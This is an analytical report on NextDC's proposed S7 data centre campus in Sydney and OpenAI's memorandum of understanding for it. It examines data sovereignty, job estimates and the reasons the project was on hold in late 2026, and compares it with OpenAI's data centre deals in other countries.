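Contracts can cover where a provider stores data, who can support the system and which changes need the customer's approval. CISC's *Data Storage, Access and Control* (2025) recommends terms like these. A contract can also require OpenAI to challenge a court order for data or warn the customer about it, where the law allows. But it can't override a valid order, and CISC warns that a foreign-owned provider may have to disclose data without the customer's knowledge.

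### The case for hosting models locally

Australia's cyber intelligence agency has made a practical argument for local hosting. Abigail Bradshaw, who heads the Australian Signals Directorate, told a parliamentary inquiry in September 2026 that her agency had access to the most advanced models, but that this access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States", according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026).

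Most of Australia's international internet traffic runs through 15 submarine cables. If an accident or an attack cut several of them, a model in Sydney could keep working, as long as its software didn't need to contact servers overseas. Banks and hospitals will have more reason to want this as they use AI for more of their daily work. Running models in Australia would also shorten delays, a smaller benefit that users would notice mainly in spoken conversations.

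Local hosting could also give Australia more influence over AI companies. Cameron Gifford, a deputy secretary in the prime minister's department, told the inquiry that the government wanted "access and influence" with companies that train models in Australia. He expected this to help police when they ask those companies to prevent dangerous misuse. However, Gifford and Bradshaw were arguing mainly for training models in Australia, and S7 would probably serve users most of the time.

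S7 would not be the only source of local capacity. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, has 29 data centre sites in Australia, according to *Global AI leaders bet on Australia's success* by Austrade, the federal trade agency. Agencies with sensitive data must use certified hosting, so both OpenAI's service and NextDC's building would need certification. Austrade nevertheless states that S7 "will give" government secure computing and calls OpenAI "an anchor customer", though the companies have announced no contract.

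### What happens if Washington switches it off?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, to block all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order applied "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. On 30 June it announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and it restored global access to Fable, as Fortune (2026) reported.

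A data centre in Sydney would not have helped. If the US government gave OpenAI the same order, OpenAI would have to stop Australians from using its models, even though S7 would still have power and working chips.

Local hosting could even make such controls easier to justify. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that lawyers disagree about whether export controls cover remote access to a model on American servers. To run a model at S7, OpenAI would have to send a copy to Australia, which looks much more like an ordinary export.

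Chris Crozier, the defence department's chief AI and information officer, told the September inquiry that the military couldn't rely on offshore technology "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". He wanted the computing, software, data and decisions all based in Australia. S7 would provide the computing, but OpenAI could still decide in San Francisco to turn off its models.

Two local infrastructure companies made a similar argument to the inquiry. Macquarie Technology wrote that "physical location alone does not guarantee sovereign control", and ResetData wanted Australia to be able to run important systems under local ownership, according to The Queenslander's *Tech companies fight to convince Aussies of benefits* (2026). Both would gain if the government bought more from Australian companies, but the June order suggests they are right about location. Their data centres would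 probably still depend on American chips.

Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, made the point more bluntly in November. After US President Donald Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said these companies needed backup capacity outside the United States. Ralston responded that nobody had said what Australia's backup was and that "we don't have sovereignty. We have a lease," according to Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026).

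There is less agreement about what Australia should do instead. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* proposes that global companies reserve part of their local capacity for Australia, and that Australia also build its own model. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* argues that matching the leading models would cost too much, and recommends that Australia try to influence how the United States shares them with allies.

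Australia could do some of both. Reserving one per cent of S7 would provide roughly 1,900 GPUs on the earlier estimate, enough to run openly available models for many essential services. These models might be less capable than OpenAI's best, but they would keep working if OpenAI withdrew, as long as the reserved computers were under Australian control. Neither company offered such a reserve in December 2025.

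### How many jobs?

OpenAI expected construction to support "thousands of skilled and indirect jobs", followed by long-term technical and operating roles. The ministers wrote of "thousands of direct and indirect jobs" during construction, and Scroggie told iTnews that "it's thousands of jobs". None of them explained how they had estimated the number.

S7 can be compared with CDC's 504 MW Marsden Park data centre, which is also in western Sydney. techpartner.news reported that the A$3.1 billion project would create 220 construction jobs and 265 operating jobs. The table scales those numbers to S7 in two ways.

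| Project | Construction jobs | Operating jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Marsden Park | 220 | 265 |
| S7, scaled by capacity (550 MW) | 240 | 290 |
| S7, scaled by cost (A$7 billion) | 500 | 600 |

Scaling by capacity is probably better for estimating operating jobs, since the number of maintenance staff depends more on a site's equipment than on its cost. It is less certain to be better for construction jobs. Marsden Park's stated cost is only about A$6 million per megawatt, half of S7's, so it may exclude some equipment, and its job count may exclude the people who would install that equipment.

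The campus could still create "thousands" of construction jobs if the figure means job-years, where one person working for three years counts as three. If 15 per cent of S7's A$7 billion went to on-site labour, at A$200,000 per worker each year, it would fund 5,250 job-years. But if construction took seven years, that would be an average of only 750 workers at a time.

Indirect jobs at suppliers, such as switchboard factories and concrete firms, raise the total further. Some studies also count "induced" jobs, such as those in cafes where construction workers spend their wages. Economists usually estimate both with a multiplier based on how much industries buy from each other. If S7 employed 500 construction workers, the total would be 1,000 jobs with a multiplier of 2 and 2,000 with a multiplier of 4.

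The simplest of these estimates assume that the extra workers would otherwise be idle, but many electricians who could build S7 would already have work elsewhere in Sydney. The estimates can also overstate local jobs if they treat imported equipment as Australian. Electrical and cooling equipment makes up more than half of a typical data centre's construction cost, and much of it is imported. The Australian Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing such multipliers more than two decades ago, after a debate about their use to support bids for industry assistance.

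S7 would bring a large but temporary boost to construction, then perhaps 300 to 600 permanent jobs. That is A$12 million to A$23 million of investment for each permanent job. Job creation is a weak reason to support a data centre, but that doesn't make S7 a bad project, because data centres exist to provide computing.

AI could add up to A$142 billion a year to Australia's economy by 2030, according to a study funded by OpenAI and reported by Information Age. That figure covers AI adoption and a stronger local industry across the whole country. Only a small part of any such gain would depend on building S7, because Australian companies were already using OpenAI's services without it.

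### Why the federal government supported it

Ministers mostly gave economic reasons for their support. Chalmers said partnerships like this one would create good jobs, build skills and spread AI adoption. Ayres emphasised construction, engineering, technical and manufacturing jobs, and wanted the benefits to reach the regions as well as the cities. Charlton said such investments would "secure Australia's place in a rapidly changing world".

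The National AI Plan aims to capture AI's opportunities, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe. It presents Australia as a stable place to build data centres, with land and the potential for plentiful renewable energy. It also argues that developing AI locally would help Australia shape ethical standards and secure technology.

The plan includes GovAI, a separate project that will host AI services for federal agencies on an Australian-based platform. The government said only that it was "considering" the role of Australian-made models.

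Scientific bodies wanted more money in the National AI Plan. The plan brought together more than A$460 million of existing funding for AI and related work, which would buy only about 2 to 3 per cent of S7's chips. In techpartner.news' *National AI Plan introduced by govt, industry supportive of roadmap*, Ryan Winn, chief executive of Science & Technology Australia, called the investments "a drop in the ocean" compared with other countries' spending. The technology and engineering academy ATSE also said, in *National AI Plan a starting point for sovereign capability; decisive action needed* (2025), that the plan lacked the necessary investment in skills and new AI industries.

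Charlton, the assistant minister, has since treated computing capacity as only a first step. His ANU Crawford School of Public Policy Annual Lecture was titled "Why Australia needs to turn compute into Sovereign AI".

In March 2026 the federal industry department, DISR, set out five things the government wants from developers in its *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026). They cover the national interest, clean energy, water, skills, and research and local capability. The first includes "data sovereignty", but the department did not define the term or require Australian ownership.

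To meet the last two expectations, OpenAI and NextDC would have to do more than they offered in December. Operators are expected to train a skilled workforce, including through apprenticeships, whereas OpenAI's courses teach people to use AI. Large computing providers are also expected to give Australian researchers, start-ups and charities access on favourable terms, and to base engineers and researchers in the country. OpenAI's start-up programme partly met this expectation, but the company had not set aside any of the campus for researchers.

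The expectations are not legally binding, as HWL Ebsworth's *Australia's new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag* notes, but federal regulators will prioritise projects that follow them closely. The government may have more leverage over a lease. If OpenAI's contract for S7 needed foreign investment approval, the treasurer could attach conditions, such as reserving computing capacity for Australian users.

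## Why was the site on hold a year later?

NextDC put S7 and its other projects without customer contracts on hold in October 2026, after a dispute over power poles in Melbourne disrupted its finances. It kept building where customers had signed, so the hold also raises the question of why OpenAI had no contract for S7 more than ten months after the MoU.

### The 250 MW contract at S4

On 20 April 2026, NextDC announced that recent contracts had added about 250 MW to its contracted utilisation, bringing it to 667 MW. It did not name the customer. The company also raised its planned capital spending for the year by A$300 million, partly to buy equipment with long delivery times for S4.

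NextDC's later statements to investors suggest that the customer was not OpenAI, even though the deal came four and a half months after the MoU and S4 is only 8 km from S7. In NextDC's *Q4 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Scroggie told analysts that customers rated AA or better accounted for the "large majority" of the roughly 495 MW contracted during the year. AA is the third-highest credit grade. S4's 250 MW was slightly more than half of the total, so the claim can be true only if S4's customer, or a company guaranteeing its payments, has a rating of AA or better. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all had one in 2025, but a company losing as much money as OpenAI would be very unlikely to get one.

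NextDC also described S4's tenant as a "hyperscale" customer. On the August call, Scroggie used "hyperscaler" for the large cloud companies and put developers of AI models in a separate group. OpenAI's models could still run at S4 if the tenant is a cloud company that sells computing to OpenAI, but NextDC has not suggested this.

The state approved S4 in December 2025, about four months before the customer signed, but NextDC did not apply for approval of S7 until March. A customer that needed a firm delivery date in western Sydney therefore had good reason to choose S4.

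### August: waiting for approval

NextDC's order book, which excludes MoUs, reached 565 MW in August. Contracted utilisation had grown by about 323 MW since the end of December, none of it at S7. The newest contract, for 73 MW in July, had financial backing from Nvidia.

Nobody mentioned OpenAI on NextDC's results call on 27 August, although several analysts asked about S7. Siraj Ahmed of Citi asked whether NextDC needed approval and power for the site in order to win more contracts that year. Scroggie replied that the company would like approvals for S5, S7 and M5 for new developments in the financial years 2029 and 2030. He did not mention NextDC's earlier target for the first phase of S7, which was at least six months before the 2029 financial year starts in July 2028.

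Scroggie was otherwise confident about S7. He said that designs and procurement of equipment with long delivery times were in place, and that NextDC would start construction as soon as it received final approval. He also said the company had addressed every issue it was required to clarify. That is hard to reconcile with the planning record, because in July the state's website still listed the project at "Prepare EIS". The project had not yet gone on public exhibition, let alone reached the stage where NextDC answers objections.

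He also said that NextDC couldn't build 250 MW before finding a customer, because every large customer wants a different design. If so, NextDC may have designed S7 to one customer's requirements, possibly OpenAI's, or Scroggie may have been referring only to the design of the parts that any tenant would need, such as the earthworks and substation.

The campus may never have depended on OpenAI alone. Oskar Tomaszewski, NextDC's chief financial officer, named S7 as a site that might qualify for lease accounting, and said such sites could have three to five large customers. Scroggie gave S7's size as 650 MW, the figure in the December press reports, although NextDC's written material still used 550 MW.

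### The power line in West Footscray

S7 stopped because of a problem at M3, NextDC's campus in West Footscray, about 700 km away. At the end of June, NextDC had 165 MW of capacity in progress at M3, mostly to meet existing contracts. The campus needed more electricity from the grid before customers could use much of it.

Jemena, the local electricity distributor, was upgrading 66-kilovolt lines to supply the site. Lines like these carry power from major substations to smaller ones and to very large customers. Residents resisted the installation of 15-metre poles, according to Radar Digital's *NextDC reduces revenue forecast by A$ 140 million after electrical delay* (2026). Ganglani reported more generally that Australians living near data centres worry about noise and the effect on power and water supplies.

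Jemena suspended parts of the work in September. NextDC passed on its reasons in October:

- Jemena had safety concerns and could not get access to some work sites because of community and stakeholder opposition.
- The local council, which is responsible for the roads, had not given its consent while further consultation took place.

NextDC did not describe any protests, although the lack of access suggests that opponents were physically blocking crews. Jemena told NextDC that it did not expect to resume work before February 2027. Based on that estimate, NextDC expects the next increase in supply in the financial year ending June 2028.

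M3 had two other problems. Later increases in its power supply depended on new transformers at the Brooklyn Terminal Station, a major substation, and the first of those was also running late. NextDC was still waiting for a planning permit for the sixth and seventh stages of the campus, which it had applied for in February 2026 under a state programme open to data centres. Victoria was to hold an election on 28 November, and its government had to avoid major decisions from 3 November, so NextDC no longer expected an answer before 2027.

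On its October investor call, NextDC discussed several ways to get power sooner, according to Quartr's machine-written *NEXTDC Investor update summary* (2026). The options included drawing more from existing connections, moving the poles or putting up temporary ones, and burying parts of the line, though burying it would not be quick.

The M3 customer was still under contract, but it might be entitled to service credits or, in some circumstances, to end the contract. NextDC was assessing whether it could claim force majeure, which excuses a company from some obligations it can't meet because of events outside its control.

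S7 is less likely to face the same dispute because it is in an industrial area close to a major substation, and NextDC plans to run its high-voltage lines under the road at nearby S4. But S7 doesn't have a grid connection agreement either, and M3 shows that a site without a connection brings in little money, even with a signed customer and nearly finished halls.

### The cuts of 21 October

NextDC responded by cutting its guidance (its forecast for investors) for the year to June 2027, but raised parts of it slightly a month later.

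| Forecast for the year to June 2027 | 27 August | 21 October | 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net revenue | A$615–640 million | A$475–500 million | A$485–500 million |
| Underlying EBITDA | A$385–410 million | A$245–265 million | A$260–275 million |
| Capital spending | A$5,250–5,750 million | A$4,500–5,000 million | A$4,500–5,000 million |

Net revenue is total revenue minus direct costs, such as the electricity that NextDC buys for its customers. The affected M3 contracts had contributed about A$140 million to the August forecasts of both net revenue and EBITDA. Losing them cut both forecasts by the same amount because NextDC had counted almost no further costs against that income. At the midpoint of its guidance, NextDC had expected underlying EBITDA to grow by 60 per cent over the year. After the October cut, it expected about 2.5 per cent.

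The October forecast was deliberately cautious. NextDC removed all income from the affected contracts, including income from capacity the customer was already paying for, because it could not reliably estimate how much it would receive. The final result could therefore be higher, although any service credits would reduce it.

NextDC's shares fell 42 per cent that day, while the midpoint of its EBITDA forecast had fallen 36 per cent. The delay does not fully explain such a large fall in the share price, since NextDC still expected to earn most of the money later. Two months earlier, Scroggie had told analysts that everything NextDC needed to meet its forecast for the year was "already locked in". Jemena had not yet halted its work when he said this, but investors had learned that a contract, a building and the chief executive's assurance did not guarantee the income.

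The wider market was also turning against such companies. In the two weeks before the announcement, Firmus cancelled its share market listing, and AirTrunk, another data centre operator, postponed the listing of its property trust, Ganglani reported. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, an American neocloud, fell below 80 cents on the dollar, a sign that investors doubted it could repay them in full.

Scroggie said that with the income from M3 delayed, NextDC had paused projects without customer contracts and moved the capital to capacity customers had already bought. It also stopped buying land. Excluding interest on construction debt, NextDC cut its capital spending forecast by about A$980 million. The table shows a smaller cut because the new forecast includes about A$230 million of that interest, which the August one left out.

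Probably little of that saving came from S7. In April, NextDC had set aside A$500 million each for M4 and S5, so pausing those two projects could account for almost all of the saving. NextDC had no approval to build at S7, and in April it had not yet decided how large the first stage would be.

### Two competitors buy a stake

On 5 November, Goodman Group and Digital Realty moved to buy up to 9.9 per cent of NextDC through an investment vehicle they own equally. They paid A$9.50 a share, according to International Business Times' *NextDC Shares Extend Rally Above A$10* (2026). NextDC's shares rose 51 per cent that day, their biggest gain since 2010, and closed at A$10.40 the next day.

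Based on those figures, the shares had closed at about A$6.53 on 4 November, less than half their price before NextDC announced the MoU. The buyers paid about 45 per cent more than the market price. Even so, Morgan Stanley suggested that A$9.50 might undervalue NextDC's existing and planned data centres. NextDC's board called the purchase "opportunistic", noting that it came only two weeks after the news about M3.

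On 9 November, Goodman and Digital Realty said they had no "present intention" of making a takeover offer but reserved the right to make one. NextDC's chairman told shareholders on 20 November that the board had received no proposal. He presented the purchase as proof of the value of NextDC's assets, as a chairman could be expected to do after such a large fall in the share price. Still, two experienced data centre owners had spent more than A$700 million on the company when many other investors were selling.

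The money from the purchase went to the shareholders who sold, so it did not help pay for S7. A 9.9 per cent stake also does not let the two companies decide what NextDC builds. A takeover could change the site's prospects, but it is hard to say in which direction. Goodman has proposed its own 500 MW campus in Eastern Creek, so it might want S7 for the extra land and grid access, or it might prefer not to build two huge campuses in one suburb.

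### The four conditions

NextDC finished reviewing its capital spending on 20 November and kept S7 on hold. The other paused projects were M4 and M5 in Melbourne, S5 in Sydney, AK1 in Auckland, and a site coded GC1. NextDC wrote that it was "moving away from investing in discretionary development projects". Most of its spending would go to existing contracts at S4, M2, M3 and Kuala Lumpur.

At the annual meeting that day, the chairman said NextDC's "approach to execution risk must change". The company would no longer pursue new developments near homes and planned to consult communities earlier, according to EconoTimes' *NEXTDC Shifts Data-Center Plans After Melbourne Community Backlash* (2026). NextDC has not named the sites near homes it may sell, but listing S7 as "on hold" suggests it still hopes to build there.

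NextDC set four conditions for putting new capital into a project. S7 did not clearly meet any of them.

| Condition | S7 in November 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer contracts | An MoU with OpenAI, but no announced contract | No |
| Expected returns above the cost of capital | No agreed rent or final building cost | Unknown |
| Power and planning sufficiently advanced | No planning consent or announced grid connection agreement | Almost certainly not |
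| Funding in place | No funding announced for the campus | No |

**Customer contracts.** The board did not say how much of a campus must be under contract before it will build. At S4, it went ahead when 250 MW of the planned 365 MW was under contract. The same share of S7 would be about 377 MW, but NextDC could build a smaller first stage for a smaller contract.

**Returns.** According to Scroggie, NextDC knows the economics of a large project once it signs the customer, because it has settled most of the building costs by then. NextDC aims to earn more than 10 per cent of a site's cost each year, which leaves limited room for error because its subordinated notes cost 8.2 per cent. If S7 cost 20 per cent more than planned and the rent stayed the same, a 10 per cent return would fall to 8.3 per cent. Scroggie thought larger sites such as S7 could exceed the minimum return, because NextDC could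 make more parts in a factory and assemble them on site.

NextDC has not defined "sufficiently advanced" and might accept something short of full consent, but in July S7 was still at the second of the state's eight planning stages. Scroggie acknowledged in August that NextDC did not yet know how the new rules on grid capacity and renewable energy would affect S7.

**Funding.** NextDC needs most of its available money for signed contracts, and by November it no longer mentioned a joint venture for S7.

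The conditions also depend on each other. Lenders want a signed customer, a customer wants a reliable delivery date, and NextDC can't give one without planning consent and a grid connection. NextDC said it wanted to preserve its development pipeline, but did not say whether the hold also covers work on the planning application.

### What remains unknown

The evidence that S7 has no binding contract is strong. NextDC announces large contracts because they move its share price, and it counts them in its contracted utilisation. It listed S7 as uncontracted two weeks before the MoU's first anniversary.

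NextDC promised more information in December 2025, but neither company has said whether the MoU is still in force or whether they are still negotiating. OpenAI does not appear to have commented publicly on the hold by early December 2026.

Their silence is weak evidence either way. ASX rules generally require a company to disclose information that would materially affect its share price. NextDC considered the MoU important enough to announce, so it would have had to at least consider announcing its end. But an MoU can expire without anyone formally ending it, and after the October fall NextDC might have judged that investors no longer gave it much value. The rules also let companies keep unfinished negotiations confidential, so the two could still be discussing a lease.

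OpenAI may also hold an option or reservation at S7. NextDC had a record level of options and reservations across its sites in August, but it did not say who held them or at which sites.

### Three explanations

**NextDC's need to save money best explains the timing.** In August, Scroggie promised to start S7 as soon as the state approved it, and eight weeks later NextDC paused it. In those eight weeks, nothing visibly changed at S7, but the company lost A$140 million of expected earnings for the year. The pause also covered several other sites, including M4, where early works had already begun. NextDC has not linked any of those projects to OpenAI, so a decision by OpenAI is unlikely to have caused the pause.

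However, a shortage of money does not explain why S7 had no contract. NextDC raised A$9.75 billion in the year to July 2026 and signed several large customers, and it kept building for them after the October cuts. If OpenAI had signed for a large part of S7, NextDC would have had a strong reason to continue the project.

**OpenAI chose not to commit.** OpenAI had from December to October to sign and did not. It may have wanted less capacity than it first expected, found a better offer or disliked the price. NextDC may instead have been the reluctant party. Asked in August about customers for M5, Scroggie said the right one was "the best credit quality at the best price". By that standard, a large cloud company would be a more attractive tenant than OpenAI.

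A weak credit rating would not necessarily have prevented a deal, because NextDC had accepted neoclouds as customers when Nvidia guaranteed their contracts for a decade or more. Neither company has announced a similar guarantee for OpenAI at S7. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI lost interest, and the lack of a contract could also mean that it was waiting for a delivery date.

**Approvals and power were too slow.** This is the best-documented reason for the lack of a contract. OpenAI could not know when S7 would open, and NextDC risked owing damages if it promised a date and missed it. At S4, approval came before the large contract, which fits this explanation. But approvals don't fully account for the delay, because developers and customers can sign a contract that takes effect only if the state approves the project. S7 had also been waiting for approval since March, so approvals don't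 explain why the hold began in October.

The most likely account combines the first and third explanations. Slow approvals made it hard to sign a customer for S7, and the trouble at M3 then led NextDC to stop funding sites without customers. OpenAI's own plans may have mattered just as much, but there is too little public information to tell.

The hold probably changed little at the site itself. Without the dispute in Melbourne, NextDC would most likely still have been working on S7's environmental impact statement in November 2026, with no data halls under construction. The larger change is that NextDC now needs a signed customer as well as state consent before it starts building. In August, it planned to start once it had the state's consent.

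## How does the Sydney plan compare with other AI data centre deals?

Like the Sydney project, most of OpenAI's earlier projects outside the United States had a large announcement but no contract afterwards. The company has since signed firmer deals in Ohio and Malaysia. Other customers have signed for roughly a gigawatt of capacity in Australia, so a general lack of demand probably doesn't explain the hold on S7.

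### OpenAI's other projects abroad

The table compares Sydney with four projects that OpenAI announced earlier in 2025. It leaves out some less advanced ones, such as a proposed campus in Argentina.

| Country | Announced | Planned size | Contract with OpenAI | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | May 2025 | 1 GW, within a 5 GW campus | Terms not public | First 200 MW built, now in testing |
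| Norway | July 2025 | 230 MW, perhaps 290 MW more | No, talks failed | Microsoft took the capacity |
| United Kingdom | September 2025 | Up to 8,000 GPUs at first, no megawatts given | No | Paused in April 2026 |
| South Korea | October 2025 | Two sites, initially 20 MW each | None announced | Delayed, still in talks in September |
| Australia | December 2025 | 550 MW | None announced | On hold |

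OpenAI does not seem to count the Korean project as part of OpenAI for Countries, since it called the Australian programme the first in the Asia-Pacific. The two arrangements are otherwise similar.

The Emirati project is the only one of the four with finished buildings meant for OpenAI. The American and Emirati presidents launched it as the first phase of a larger campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The developer is G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE president's brother, who is also the country's national security adviser. In early December 2026, 19 months after the launch, a G42 subsidiary announced that it had finished two buildings (Nagraj, *UAE–US AI Campus*, 2026). Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the subsidiary was starting to commission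 them, which means testing the power and cooling before use.

Those buildings make up 4 per cent of the planned 5 GW, and the rest is less certain. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026. Officials have since been revising the plan and will probably spread the later phases across several sites, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 said work was progressing as planned.

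Norway is the closest parallel to Sydney. In *Introducing Stargate Norway*, OpenAI welcomed the opportunity to be "an initial offtaker with the option to scale over time", and it used the same words about S7 four months later. OpenAI never completed a contract for the Norwegian site, so the "option to scale" in Sydney was probably also a stock phrase rather than a right NextDC had granted.

Nscale, a British neocloud, was developing the Norwegian campus at Narvik. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted about half of the site's 230 MW but could not agree on terms with Nscale. In April 2026, Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more chips at the site, where it had already committed US$6.2 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI then said it would get its Norwegian computing through Microsoft, because it had already promised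 to spend US$250 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

The Narvik project therefore went ahead, and OpenAI may run its models there without becoming Nscale's tenant. OpenAI could do the same in Australia, where Microsoft also has data centres.

The British project was vaguer from the start. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI said only that it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs, perhaps rising to 31,000. Under the assumptions used earlier for S7, 8,000 GPUs would need about 16 to 23 MW. OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026 and said it would proceed when regulation and energy costs made long-term investment possible, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

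Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* reported that there was no construction or planning application for a data centre at Cobalt Park, the only site the partners had named. Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, told the magazine that OpenAI's concerns were real but "unlikely to be the whole story". He thought the company was also reducing its risks before a share market listing.

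British ministers had been as enthusiastic as Australian ones. The Guardian found that the UK government had announced an unsigned £1.9 billion contract with Nscale, and that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key Stargate UK site before the launch (The Next Web, *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project*, 2026). The Sydney plan is further along, since NextDC owns the land and has applied for planning approval.

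In South Korea, OpenAI announced partnerships with Samsung and SK to supply memory chips and expand data centre capacity. In February 2026, the partners expected to break ground on two data centres in March, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Accelerates Collaboration with Samsung and SK*. But in September, Kim Kyoung-hoon, who heads OpenAI Korea, said the project was taking longer than expected. Kim said this was because AI technology had changed so quickly that OpenAI now needed different data centres from those it had imagined a year earlier, Ahn (2026) reported for iNews24.

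A design for S7 could go out of date in the same way while NextDC waits for approval. Kim also said OpenAI was talking to several Korean infrastructure companies about processing users' requests inside the country. A similar arrangement in Australia could give local customers much of what S7 was meant to provide, using far less than 550 MW.

### How often do these announcements become buildings?

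One of the four earlier projects has produced buildings for OpenAI so far. The Norwegian project could count as a second success, because the campus is going ahead and OpenAI expects to use it.

Four cases are too few to give a useful success rate. With one success in four, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of underlying rates that fit the result) runs from less than 1 per cent to 81 per cent. With two successes it runs from 7 to 93 per cent.

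Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the projects as independent. Nscale was a partner in both Norway and the UK, and news of OpenAI's retreat from each came within a week of each other, while OpenAI was cutting back its spending plans. The projects are also young, and large data centres often take more than two years to complete, so the Korean sites could still go ahead.

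In the UAE, two governments had agreed on the project, and a developer close to the ruling family began building within months. Nscale and NextDC, by contrast, are commercial developers that need paying customers, and Nscale found a customer other than OpenAI at Narvik. These cases suggest that S7 could go ahead without OpenAI, and that an announcement by OpenAI is weak evidence that it will become the tenant.

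A lease does not guarantee that a data centre will be built either. Microsoft agreed in 2025 to lease computing capacity at another Nscale site, in Loughton near London, but has since pulled out, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). The site may not get grid power until the 2030s, according to Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026). Nscale said it remained committed to the project. NextDC's customer at M3 is also waiting for power.

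### Two deals in which OpenAI committed

On 18 August 2026, Nvidia announced that it had helped secure a campus in Ohio for OpenAI. The deal covers 4.25 GW at first, nearly eight times the size of S7, and Nvidia may add another 3.75 GW. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is Nvidia's partner in providing the land, power and building shells. OpenAI will run the computers and pay the lease. Nvidia will support part of the lease and power commitments for about 4 GW over 20 years (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike*).

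Nvidia's guarantee starts in stages as the data centres open between 2028 and 2030. Until each one opens, SB Energy and its lenders probably carry most of the risk of delays and higher building costs. After that, OpenAI owes the rent. If OpenAI cannot pay, Nvidia covers part of what it owes, and the landlord has to absorb the rest or find another tenant.

Nvidia has a good reason to take on this risk. The site is reserved for its equipment, and it expects to earn US$150 billion to US$200 billion from each generation of systems installed there. Nvidia says this is not circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own sales, because OpenAI is responsible for the lease. That is fair while OpenAI is paying, but if OpenAI stops, the guarantee would leave Nvidia paying rent on buildings full of its own products.

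Nvidia also argues that another customer could take over the site. This is plausible if only OpenAI gets into trouble, but much less so if demand for AI computing falls everywhere, because other possible tenants would be cutting back too.

The second deal is with Firmus, the Australian neocloud. *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement in September 2026 for dedicated computing capacity at two sites in Malaysia, becoming an anchor customer. OpenAI is buying computing capacity from Firmus, whereas in Ohio it is leasing space for computers.

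If OpenAI must pay for unused computing, as Firmus's earlier customers must, OpenAI carries the risk of having ordered too much, for perhaps five years. After that, Firmus has to find a new customer for ageing chips, and it may still owe rent on the buildings. Firmus also depends on OpenAI's ability to pay. It cancelled its share market listing a month later, so it may have less of its own money to absorb a loss.

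| Risk | Who probably carries it in Malaysia | Who probably carries it in Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| The site opens late | Firmus | SB Energy and its lenders |
| OpenAI needs less computing than it ordered | OpenAI, until the contract ends | OpenAI |
| OpenAI cannot pay | Firmus and its lenders | The landlord, with Nvidia covering part |
| The chips lose value | Firmus, after the contract ends | OpenAI, or whoever buys them for it |

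In Sydney, neither company has disclosed taking on any of these risks. NextDC has spent money on land and planning, but OpenAI has not announced any payment it would owe if it withdrew.

OpenAI committed to the Ohio deal about two years before the first data centres there are due to open, so a distant opening date would not by itself explain why S7 has no contract, though an uncertain date might.

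S7 would also meet only a small part of OpenAI's needs. Nvidia puts its existing and planned business with OpenAI at about 12 GW through 2030, and all of S7 would be less than 5 per cent of that. The Malaysian sites could serve some Asian users that OpenAI might otherwise have served from Sydney, but they would not keep Australian data in Australia.

NextDC could ask Nvidia for the same kind of guarantee. Nvidia says it will support only exceptional sites and that most customers will still arrange their own support. However, it gave financial backing to NextDC's 73 MW contract in July, so S7 would not be too small to qualify.

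Other electricity users also carry some risk, because a network company may upgrade the grid for a data centre that never opens. On 5 November OpenAI promised "financial assurances" to protect these users if it cancels or delays a project, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). It also repeated an earlier promise to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need, and promised to publish construction plans and noise forecasts before building starts. OpenAI made these commitments two days after US elections in which data centres were a campaign issue. It is unclear whether the commitments would cover a Sydney campus that NextDC owns.

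### Who else is signing in Australia?

On 5 May 2026, CDC announced a 555 MW contract, slightly larger than the whole of S7. CDC called it the largest data centre contract in Australia's history, according to NZX's *CDC signs 555MW data centre contract with US customer* (2026). The unnamed American customer has a "high-end investment grade" credit rating, which almost certainly rules out OpenAI.

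The 30-year term includes renewal options of up to 20 years, so the customer may have committed to only ten. Ten years would still be roughly long enough for a site earning NextDC's target return to recover its cost.

CDC had two advantages over S7. It will supply the capacity from campuses it was already developing, and deliver it in its 2028 and 2029 financial years. It was also in a stronger financial position than NextDC is now. CDC planned to spend about six times its forecast earnings in the 2027 financial year, whereas NextDC plans to spend about 18 times its own, even after the October cuts. The two companies measure earnings slightly differently, and CDC's spending figure excludes land. CDC did not need more money from shareholders for the contract, though they had put in A$500 million in February.

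Firmus signed a smaller contract in March with a global technology company it did not name. The contract covers about 18,400 Nvidia chips at a new data centre in Melbourne, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia-Backed AI Startup Firmus Signs New Contract Ahead of IPO* (2026). The chips would need roughly 37 to 52 MW, depending on whether the estimate uses the power of Nvidia's 2025 racks or Firmus's average.

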